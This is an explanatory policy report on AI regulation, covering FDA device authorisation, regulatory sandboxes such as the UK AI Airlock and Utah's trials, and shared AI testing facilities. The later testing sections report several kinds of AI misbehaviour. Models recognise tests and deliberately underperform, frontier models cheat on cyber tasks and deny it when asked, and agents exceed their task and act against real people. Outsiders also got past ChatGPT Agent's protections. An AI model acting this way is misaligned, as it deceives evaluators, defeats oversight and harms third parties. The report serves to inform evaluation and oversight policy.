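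Age can also mislead when the method inside a device changes. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Software for this task has existed for decades, but DeepHealth's is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Experience with the older software shows which abnormalities are easy to miss, but it is much less useful for predicting when a foundation model will fail.

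*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that image analysis was still the most common use of AI, but its share had fallen.

Years may be the wrong unit for software, though, because a popular AI tool can read a million scans in one year and its maker can record every answer. In principle, those records could reveal the tool's faults much faster than decades of scattered reports about hospital beds, but only if somebody checks the answers against what turned out to be wrong with the patient. European hospitals used stents for years and learned little because they did not connect each stent to the patient's later health. By Lunde's figures, published research seldom checks an AI tool's answers against patients' actual conditions.

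Generative AI, which produces text or images rather than just a score or a mark on a scan, is the least mature of all. The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses it. In November the FDA gave breakthrough status to software that drafts radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status gives the company faster and closer contact with the FDA, but not permission to sell the software.

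American policy on these devices was still unsettled in late 2026. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess their risks, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Britain's regulator is exploring similar questions through a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA also plans to give priority to new guidance on AI, among other subjects, in the 2027 fiscal year. Stern's evidence suggests that new guidance could shorten reviews considerably.

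The discussion paper suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that explains a test result to a patient would face lighter requirements than one that orders treatment by itself. Industry broadly likes this approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports it but asks for refinements, and warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay useful tools or discourage investment.

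The FDA's two questions don't cover how well people understand the ways a device can fail, which is what mattered in Rogers's results. Two tools could act equally independently and do equal harm when wrong, even if one has years of checked results and the other has none. The FDA could reasonably rely more on monitoring and liability for the first. The second is more like a new stent, for which a premarket trial was worth the wait.

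## What have the first AI sandboxes produced?

Regulators now run sandboxes for AI in medicine, finance, public services and other fields, but these schemes offer firms different things. Some advise firms on how existing rules apply to a new product, which makes deployment easier without removing any protection. Others lend firms data and computing power, which can improve how well a deployed product works but don't shorten a legal review. A few suspend rules for a limited time so that firms can launch sooner. The effect on safety then depends on how useful the suspended rules were and what replaces them.

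Since 2021, Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox that offers advice but exempts nobody from the law. One early participant, the national welfare agency NAV, wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away, so it could skip unnecessary meetings with those who would soon return. The sandbox's report concluded that NAV could probably use such a tool lawfully, but that its right to train the tool on past claimants' records was much less clear. This advice may have protected the claimants' privacy, but it gave NAV a reason to hold back on developing the tool.

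The Supercharged Sandbox, which Britain's FCA opened in 2025, lends financial firms computing power from the chip company Nvidia, along with data and software. Firms use it to test whether an idea works before they offer it to anyone. Because no customers are involved, none can lose money, but the FCA also can't learn how they would fare. The FCA has a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for firms ready to use AI with real customers.

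Singapore's assurance sandbox pairs organisations that use generative AI with companies that specialise in testing it. In a 2025 pilot, 17 organisations worked with 16 testing companies. The programme is closest to an advice sandbox, except that private testers give most of the advice.

### Europe's version

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another country's. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the law lets firms develop, train and test a new AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, in real-world conditions where appropriate. Before testing begins, the firm and the regulator agree on a plan. Draft rules that the European Commission published in December 2025 would require the plan to cover the goals, timetable, methods and safeguards.

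A firm can later use documents from the sandbox as evidence that its system complies with the Act. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, because the authorities only have to take the documents into account. It could still save time, since a company that has already shown a regulator how it measured the errors of its CV-sorting software shouldn't have to start again with an assessor.

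The Act also protects participants from fines for breaking it during the test, as long as they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. Suppose the regulator tells the CV-sorting company to check error rates by age and sex, and the company does. If the Act turns out to have also required a check by disability, the regulator can't fine the company for leaving it out.

Participants remain liable for any harm they cause to others. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review fear that this will deter developers from joining. But liability also gives firms a reason to test carefully, and an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can still seek compensation. The protection from fines has mattered little so far, since the Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

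Member states originally had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the deadline to August 2027 as part of a deal to amend the Act. According to Marcelin, the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found in August 2025 that only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review also reports one running sandbox as of May 2026, but this figure may come from the same count, and other countries may have opened sandboxes since.

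Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by December the Spanish authority had published guidelines on complying with the Act, drawing on the experience. Germany's network regulator, its data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse simulated a sandbox in 2025 to learn how they would run a real one.

Marcelin warns that if countries run their sandboxes differently, firms may choose the most lenient one. The Act requires national authorities to report every year on what their sandboxes achieved and on any incidents. Those reports could eventually provide figures on harm, provided they also record how many people each system affected.

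### What the early schemes have to show

| Sandbox | Participants | What they tested | Main result so far | Measured harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Airlock, pilot (2024–25) | 4 of about 40 applicants finished | Errors, explanations and monitoring in medical AI | Recommendations for guidance | None measured |
| UK AI Airlock, phase 2 (2025–26) | 7 of 51 applicants | Limits on a product's purpose, accuracy and updates | 31 recommendations | None measured |
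| Utah's AI office (since 2024) | Firms with individual agreements | A mental health chatbot and AI prescription renewals | A 2025 state law on mental health chatbots | Planned for the prescribing trial |
| Norway's data protection sandbox (since 2021) | Public bodies and firms | Whether uses of personal data were lawful | Published legal advice | No known figures |
| Spain's AI Act sandbox (since 2025) | 12 high-risk systems | Compliance with the AI Act | Guidelines for other firms | No known figures |
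| Germany's simulation (2025) | Regulators and firms | The sandbox process itself | Lessons for a real sandbox | None possible |
| Singapore's assurance pilot (2025) | 17 organisations and 16 testers | Generative AI products | Advice on testing and a longer-term sandbox | No known figures |
| UK Supercharged Sandbox (since 2025) | Financial firms | Early ideas, using borrowed data and computing | Prototypes | None possible without live customers |

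Most of these schemes have produced documents. Better guidance can help many firms that never took part. For example, once the FDA had explained what it wanted from the first medical device makers, later ones benefited. But a guidance document is evidence of faster deployment only if someone measures how long firms took to deploy before and after it was published.

The AI Airlock has published the most detail. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs it to find where medical device rules don't suit AI. The MHRA states in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the scheme is not a route to market, so a firm that completes it still needs whatever approval the law requires. Joining is free, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* says firms must fund their own studies.

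The Airlock tests products in three settings. In a simulation, experts discuss in a workshop how the rules would apply to a product. In a virtual test, the firm tries the product on stored or artificial data. A "real-world" test runs the product where it would normally be used, but its output is not used in decisions about patients. In phase 2, the "real-world" tests used past or artificial data, and four of the seven participants took part only in workshops.

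These arrangements protect patients, but nobody could measure whether the AI made patients better or worse off, because it never affected their care.

### SmartGuideline: fewer errors, but compared with what?

SmartGuideline, from the British company AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about treatment. Language models sometimes give plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations. SmartGuideline is designed to prevent this by looking up the relevant passages in official British guidelines and basing its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

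In the main test, doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot, without knowing which one they were using. Human reviewers then checked 436 responses from each. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations and ChatGPT-4o produced 23, or 5.3 per cent. Some of ChatGPT-4o's answers contradicted the guidelines they were supposed to follow, and others cited the wrong source.

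An earlier version of SmartGuideline had been just as free of hallucinations, but it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions, or 8.5 per cent, whereas ChatGPT-4o answered all 80 questions in its group. Strict safety rules had made SmartGuideline bad at understanding unusual wording, and it lacked data on medicines. AutoMedica added some of that data, and in the later test SmartGuideline left only 5 of 436 questions unanswered, against 3 for ChatGPT-4o. SmartGuideline still struggled with some phrasing. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

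So the product became more useful between the two tests, and its measured safety did not fall. The sandbox may have contributed to this. In interviews for an independent evaluation by the University of Nottingham, participants said they would have done this kind of work eventually, but the Airlock made them do it sooner. Without a similar firm outside the Airlock for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much sooner.

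The safety result is also less certain than a rate of zero suggests. A tool that gives no false answers in 436 tries could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 0.7 per cent, or about 70 false answers in 10,000 questions. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer general models would be harder to beat.

AutoMedica treated unanswered questions as harmless, since a doctor who gets no answer has no false information to act on. That is true only if the doctor then looks up the answer, and a doctor in a hurry may guess instead. The test also didn't compare SmartGuideline with the practice it would replace, doctors consulting the guidelines themselves. The MHRA never saw the data firms used in their tests, so it had to rely on their results.

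Another pilot produced an early result that is easy to overinterpret. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors medical AI, tracked how often staff at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed about the same in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were four trainees who often worked at night, while Leeds had three experienced radiographers and one trainee working normal hours. The MHRA calls the Glasgow result a pattern of over-reliance in the summary of its report, but in the detailed account it says only that the result may suggest one.

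The caution in the detailed account is justified. Trainees who increasingly agree with the AI may have stopped thinking for themselves, or they may be learning from an AI that is usually correct. To tell the difference, Newton's Tree would need to know which X-rays the AI misread and whether the trainees accepted those mistakes more often over time.

### TORTUS: when the laboratory flatters the product

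TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. British hospitals and surgeries already use it. It belongs to the lowest-risk class of medical device, which a company can certify for itself, only because it is supposed to record what happened. If it suggests a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it is doing the work of a higher-risk device, which would need an outside assessment.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that TORTUS produced possible out-of-scope content in about 39 per cent of real-world notes without its safety features and 20 per cent with them.

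The company's own account, in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), gives much lower figures, with out-of-scope content falling from 2.9 per cent of text to 1.3 per cent. The two sets of figures are compatible because the company divided each note into short chunks and counted the chunks. If a note has 17 chunks and each has a 2.9 per cent chance of going out of scope, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. At 1.3 per cent per chunk, it is 20 per cent. The figure per note matters more to a doctor who signs whole notes.

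TORTUS's note-taking software for doctors has two safety features, and both did better in virtual tests than in the real world. The Shell, which finds and removes hallucinated content, cut the share of out-of-scope chunks from 2.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent in virtual tests, a fall of 86 per cent, compared with a fall of 55 per cent on real-world data. The other feature blocks instructions meant to trick the model into doing something it shouldn't. It worked well in virtual tests full of such instructions but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors hardly ever give them.

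A regulator that saw only the virtual results would therefore have thought both features more useful than they were. The sandbox contributed to product safety by exposing this gap between a company's tests and real use, the same kind of gap that Epic's sepsis system had. But TORTUS already had both features when it joined, so the features, not the sandbox, caused the fall from 39 to 20 per cent.

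It is also hard to say how much harm the remaining 20 per cent could do, because an out-of-scope sentence might be a dangerous false diagnosis or a harmless remark. Doctors have to review each note before they save it, but experts at the MHRA's workshops expected this review to weaken, because people check less carefully once a product has been right many times. Some suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much of it they change. The firms also carried out and analysed all the tests themselves.

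TORTUS's notes should be compared with doctors' own notes, not with perfect ones. The clinicians involved admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99 per cent accuracy in theirs. The Airlock didn't test whether doctors make more serious mistakes than TORTUS when they type notes from memory at the end of a long day. If they do, TORTUS could make patients safer even with its faults.

The EU might have missed these findings because its draft rules admit only systems that are not yet on the market, which would exclude TORTUS. That restriction fits the aim of helping new products launch, but a regulator can learn more about how people behave with products that are already in use.

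### Has the Airlock changed any rules?

The clearest candidate is the rule on updates. British law had no equivalent of the American plans that let makers update AI devices without a new review, and several Airlock participants found this a serious obstacle. Panakeia, which makes software that looks for signs of cancer in tissue images, compared two versions of its product. The new version was more accurate and had the same purpose and level of risk, but the guidance was unclear about whether this counted as a significant change. A cautious firm might therefore submit the whole product again.

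NHS England used the Airlock to work out what an update plan might look like for a tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. The plan covers changes to the model and to the instructions it receives. It blocks any update that makes the summaries less complete or less faithful to the records than a set limit allows. DeepX Health, which makes software for assessing skin lesions, raised the harder case of a hospital that stops asking a doctor to confirm the AI's answers, which changes the risk to patients without any change to the software.

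Draft regulations that would allow update plans in Britain appeared while the MHRA was writing up phase 2. The Airlock may have helped shape them. But the United States already had such plans and regulators in several other countries were working on them, so Britain would quite possibly have followed anyway. The draft covers only devices that an outside body has to assess, which leaves out both TORTUS and Panakeia's software.

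The independent evaluation of phase 2 found that participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it. The evaluation didn't measure whether their products reached patients sooner or caused less harm. Participants most consistently asked the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clear guidance. One said the "real value will come" when that happens.

The British government seems to think the scheme is worth continuing. MHRA (2026) announced £3.6 million for the next three years. In November the Airlock opened a new branch for AI in mental health, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. If the Airlock keeps taking about seven products a year, the new funding comes to around £170,000 for each, on top of what the firms spend. That price is reasonable if the resulting guidance saves hundreds of firms a few months each, but high if only the participants benefit.

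### Suspending rules in Utah

Utah's Office of AI Policy goes further than the Airlock because it can agree to relax state rules for a particular company during a trial. The office lets companies test products under customised oversight while it studies what new rules the state might need (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*).

The Utah office's first agreement, in 2024, was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 Utah passed a law that restricts what companies offering mental health chatbots can do with users' data and gives some legal protection to those that follow stated safety practices. No other early AI sandbox has such a clear link to a new law. But the law came only months after the agreement, so it must have relied more on the office's wider research than on results from the trial.

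In January 2026 Utah announced a bolder trial with Doctronic, an AI health company. Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes riskier ones such as strong painkillers. For each group of medicines, doctors review the first 250 renewals before the system works alone.

Faster deployment might prevent harm here, since people whose prescriptions run out may stop taking medicines they need. It might also cause harm, if the system renews a medicine that a doctor would have stopped. The first 250 reviews can't show which effect is larger. Even if doctors find nothing wrong in any of them, the true rate of bad renewals could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

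Utah planned to measure outcomes including how quickly patients get their medicines, how reliably they take them and how safe they are. That makes its trial more promising than the Airlock as a test of whether a sandbox can improve speed and safety together. But to interpret the results, Utah would also need to follow similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the ordinary way. People who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than those who go to a doctor, in which case they would have fewer problems whatever the AI did.

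### The fight over the SANDBOX Act

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would offer companies similar relief from federal rules. An AI company could ask the White House's science and technology office to have a federal rule waived or changed for its product, and the agency responsible for the rule would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The company would have to explain how it would limit the risks, and it would have to report harmful incidents.

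Cruz argues that many federal rules are older than modern AI and block useful products for no good reason, which helps China catch up. He also denies that the bill gives companies a free pass, since they would still have to obey every rule the government had not waived. If a product worked well without a rule, Congress would have evidence for repealing that rule for everyone.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to the bill. Opponents mainly argue that it would let companies use the public as test subjects and let a political office set aside protections that expert agencies wrote. Companies with connections in Washington could also win exemptions that their competitors don't get.

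Cruz is right that old rules can block good products. For example, a rule that requires a human signature may do nothing for safety if the signer never reads the document. Experience with medical devices also supports lifting some reviews, but the benefits there seemed to come mostly from products that people had understood for decades, and few AI products have been understood for that long.

The length of the waivers is the weakest part of the bill. Tests in the original British sandbox usually lasted up to six months. After ten years, a company would have built its whole business around the exemption, and Congress would find it hard to bring the rule back even if the results were poor. A better waiver would last a year or two and end automatically unless the company published its error rates alongside those of similar products under the ordinary rules. Cruz would still get most of what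 he wants, and Congress would learn more.

### Europe's new recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that governments should set clear conditions for who can take part, who is liable and how a product gets from the test to the market. They should also be able to stop tests that fail or could cause harm. The principles allow temporary exemptions from rules, so they cover more than the supervised testing at the centre of the AI Act.

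The Commission proposed the non-binding recommendation in September together with a new law on innovation. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On this view, national sandboxes would show which rules get in the way, and lawmakers could then change them. That depends on regulators in different countries recording their results in a comparable form.

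The Council encourages governments to collect results and write joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, which is more than most existing schemes have. It also wants them to arrange cross-border tests, though earlier attempts at this in finance went badly. The Commission drew up no impact assessment for its proposal, according to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), so the EU is recommending sandboxes without having first estimated what they would achieve.

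### A trial that could settle the question

No AI sandbox has yet shown that its participants launched sooner and caused less harm than similar firms outside it. Studies of the original British sandbox had a comparison group, but they measured funding, not launch speed or harm. AI sandboxes have mostly compared one product with another, or a product with and without its safety features.

A regulator with more good applicants than places could run a much better test at little extra cost. The Airlock turned away 44 of its 51 applicants in phase 2. The MHRA could remove unsuitable applications and then choose among the rest by lottery. The firms that won a place would be similar on average to those that didn't, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the sandbox. To keep the mix of products it needs, the MHRA could hold a separate lottery for each regulatory question it wanted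 to study.

It would then follow both groups for about three years and measure how long each firm took to get its product into lawful use and how often the product made serious errors. Doctors would identify the errors by checking a random sample of each product's output without knowing which group it came from.

The analysis should include firms that never launch. If the sandbox leads firms to abandon five bad products, it has prevented harm that wouldn't show up in the error rates of the remaining products. The regulator should estimate total harm as well as harm per use, and compare the errors with those of doctors doing the same work without AI.

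The main difficulty is that so few firms take part. Suppose firms normally take an average of 18 months to reach the market, with a standard deviation of nine months, and the sandbox cuts the average to 12. A trial would need about 36 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At seven places a year, the Airlock would admit only 21 firms in three years, so the smallest saving it could detect with the same reliability would be about eight months. Several countries could reach 36 by pooling their results, which is the best argument for the Council's common approach to evaluation.

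For the second measure, the number of products matters more than the number of answers checked from each. If doctors check 200 answers from each of 36 products per group, they have 7,200 answers per group. But errors cluster, because a flaw in one product affects many of its answers, so a single bad product could account for most of the errors in its group.

A lottery between firms would also miss any benefit that reaches everyone. If the MHRA publishes good guidance after a test, the firms that lost the lottery can read it too, so the gap between the groups shrinks even though the sandbox has worked. To measure that effect, the MHRA could list 20 unclear points in its rules and pick ten at random to work on first. It could then compare products held up by those ten points with products held up by the other ten, looking at how quickly they reached patients and how safely they worked.

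## Can shared testing facilities serve both aims?

Firms in Britain's AI Airlock had to pay for and run their own tests. A shared testing facility instead gives many developers the same ready-made evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. The facility may be a laboratory whose staff run the tests, or free software that anyone can download. Either could save developers money and expose faults they would otherwise miss.

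### Why firms build too few tests

Suppose ten developers want to check whether their models give dangerous advice about medicines. A good test suite costs £2 million to build, mostly to pay the doctors who write the questions, and £50,000 to run on each model. Each developer would gain £500,000 from the results because it would lose fewer customers and lawsuits.

| | Building | Running | Total | Per developer |
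|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate suites | £20 million | £0.5 million | £20.5 million | £2.05 million |
| One shared suite | £2 million | £0.5 million | £2.5 million | £250,000 |

No developer would spend £2.05 million to gain £500,000, so if they all act alone, nobody builds the suite. If they share it, each has a net gain of £250,000.

Developers may still fail to share a testing suite, because each would rather let the others pay to build it and then use it for £50,000. At least five have to contribute, because with only four, each would pay £550,000, more than the suite is worth to them. The developers could solve this free-rider problem themselves by shutting out anyone who doesn't pay. But a club of developers has a reason to write an easy test, and no reason to count the benefit to people outside the club whom a safer model would protect. That benefit is a better argument for public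 money than the free-rider problem.

Sharing a test suite works less well when developers need different things. If each of the ten had to spend another £300,000 adapting the suite to its own product, the total cost would be £5.5 million, more than their combined gain of £5 million.

A shared test suite can also miss the same flaw in every model. Suppose ten models all have the same flaw, and any one suite has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If all ten models are tested with one suite, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody finds the flaw. With ten suites that different teams built independently, the chance falls to about six in a million, though the team that finds the flaw would have to tell the others. A sensible compromise is to share the software that runs the tests and let many groups write the questions.

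### What exists in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built something close to a shared testing facility. In 2024 it released *Inspect*, free software with ready-made parts for giving a model instructions and tools, holding a conversation with it and having another model grade its answers, so evaluators can concentrate on writing the tasks. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes a companion collection of dozens of ready-made tests, which AISI built with two outside organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) expect Inspect to cut costs significantly for new testing firms. They point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, but the number of users doesn't show how much anyone has saved.

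AISI also tests leading models itself, before and after release. It checks whether they could help with cyberattacks or evade human control, and how well their safeguards work. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Its American counterpart has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards so testers can see what the underlying model can do. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the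 US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The EU's testing and experimentation facilities are networks of laboratories and real-world sites for AI in farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. They have more than €220 million in EU and national money over five years from 2023. A company with a fruit-picking robot can test it in a real orchard without owning the orchard. This is mainly relevant to how well products work in use and how safe they are, whereas AISI concentrates on the most advanced models and the largest risks.

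Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and later made it open source. It combines software tests of qualities such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of how a company manages its AI. The company can show the resulting report to customers, but the report doesn't certify that a product is safe. A related tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models. Singapore's assurance sandbox adds human testers.

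Industry has its own shared tests. MLCommons, a group of companies and academics, runs the MLPerf tests, which measure how fast computers train and run AI. In 2024 it added AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how they answer thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm.

Almost all of this testing is voluntary. The main exception among these places is the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. But developers can do much of this work themselves. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes that shared practices will later contribute to formal standards.

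In the United States, government review of AI models is only loosely voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies would share powerful models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order stated that this would not become a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that within weeks, before the voluntary process existed, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review officials finalised in August applies only to "closed" models, whose developers keep control of them. Companies that let anyone download their models would avoid both the testing and the waiting period.

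### Flaws that outsiders found

The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The American centre found a way past the product's protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Because the repair was so quick, outside testing in this case made the product safer while hardly slowing deployment.

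Other accounts are vaguer. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes concrete security improvements at both companies to American testing done in partnership with AISI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers dealt with before release. The minister did not say how many there were or how serious they were.

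Safeguards against some kinds of malicious request have become stronger. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from outside testing, since developers were working on their safeguards anyway.

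A count of the flaws outsiders find can't settle this, because the company's own staff might have found the same ones. It would be better for both teams to search separately and then compare lists. Suppose the company finds 20 flaws, the outsiders find 10, and five are on both lists. The outsiders have added five. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both teams missed. The company found half of the outsiders' flaws, so if it found about half of all the flaws, there are about 40 in total and 15 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

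### Has shared testing saved anyone time?

These accounts describe repairs but don't measure whether a product reached buyers or won approval sooner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest how testing could speed up that process. AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them, and public buyers would choose from the certified firms. A buyer could then use existing results in place of some of its own testing, much as fifty hospitals could accept one trial of a sepsis tool. This is still a proposal, and AISI would need a wider mandate to carry out its part.

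American experience in 2026 suggests the opposite so far. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The lack of a settled procedure may have been part of the problem. Stern's research on medical devices suggests that the first firms through an unsettled process wait longest. A fixed 30-day review adds a month for a company that is ready to launch, but it need not delay one that would have spent those 30 days testing anyway.

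To find out whether shared tests save time, a government could ask half of its purchasing departments, chosen at random, to accept a common test report. It would then compare how long the two halves took to buy AI products and how many serious faults appeared afterwards.

### How a test makes models better

Tests can also raise capability, because developers train models to improve on what they can measure. A team tries several versions of a model, keeps the one with the highest score and looks through its failures for problems to fix. When rivals use the same test, everyone can see which method worked and copy it.

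ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled photographs, helped speed up progress in image recognition. Teams competed every year to identify what was in the pictures, and the winner's error rate fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to about 2 per cent in 2017. Faster chips also helped, but the 2012 competition convinced many researchers to switch to neural networks.

Test scores can rise partly because models fit the test too closely. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this in 2019 by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old ones generally still did better. The progress was therefore real, although the original scores were too high.

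A shared test could direct the same effort towards safety if it measures safety and usefulness together. A test that counted only false answers would have given both versions of SmartGuideline the same score, although the earlier one left far more questions unanswered. If the test counted only answered questions, developers would have a reason to let the model guess. Developers could also use a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, to train a model in that skill, which is one reason for institutes to keep some tests private.

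### Models that recognise tests, or cheat in them

An evaluation of behaviour is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.1 per cent of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.3 per cent, a seventh of the true rate. Disguising the tests so that it recognises only half of them raises the measured rate to about 1 per cent, which is still only half the true rate.

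Test environments are hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a closed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model might also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do. AISI tested ten ways of detecting this. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training a model briefly on correct answers often brought out its full ability, but it also improved some models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

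Cheating is a more immediate problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 15 of those 60, only 45 of its passes are legitimate. The cheating also matters apart from the score, because a model that breaks a test's rules may break a customer's rules too. Evaluators usually look for cheating by reading the record of what the model did, and AISI has released free software called Transect to help with very long records. Reading the record can expose a shortcut that leaves traces, but it is less likely to expose a model that quietly fails on purpose.

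A shared testing facility may have to pause if a test does harm, and a pause can hold up every developer that relies on it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task in a cyber evaluation and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

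### Scores that mislead

A single score can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model gets a task right 80 per cent of the time, its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 99 per cent, but its chance of three successes is only 51 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is the right one for judging danger, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A hospital needs the tool to work every time, so 51 per cent is closer to the figure it should use. A shared facility should therefore publish the result of each attempt so that users can calculate the figure they need.

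Scores can also be too low if a test limits how much computing power agents can use. AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed both the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how quickly the most advanced models seemed to be improving. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

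This weakens the economic case for sharing, which relies on tests being cheap to reuse. If running the medicine suite cost £1 million per model instead of £50,000, no developer would run it for a gain of £500,000, even if the government gave the suite away. The government would also have to pay for the runs or require developers to do them. AISI partly addresses this with a free tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where the result is still uncertain. That should reduce waste, but difficult tests would still be expensive to run.

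### Secrecy

Tests work better when some of their questions are secret. In 2024, the company Scale AI wrote new school-level maths problems to match a popular public test. Several models scored clearly lower on the new problems, probably because they had seen the public questions or similar ones in training. The leading models showed little sign of this. To avoid this problem, AILuminate publishes some of its prompts for practice and keeps others hidden for the official grade.

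Buyers can't use unpublished test results, and rivals can't learn from them. The American centre has stopped publishing its reports, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News. Former officials also said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that the findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The government's framework for testing advanced models was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can hardly prepare for a test, and outsiders can hardly judge it, without knowing what it covers.

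Testers could keep the questions secret and still publish what they tested, how much computing power they used and what they found. AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in the summer of 2026, so publication is possible even on a sensitive subject. Publishing may be harder when the model belongs to a company whose cooperation the testers need.

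### Testers who need the developer's permission

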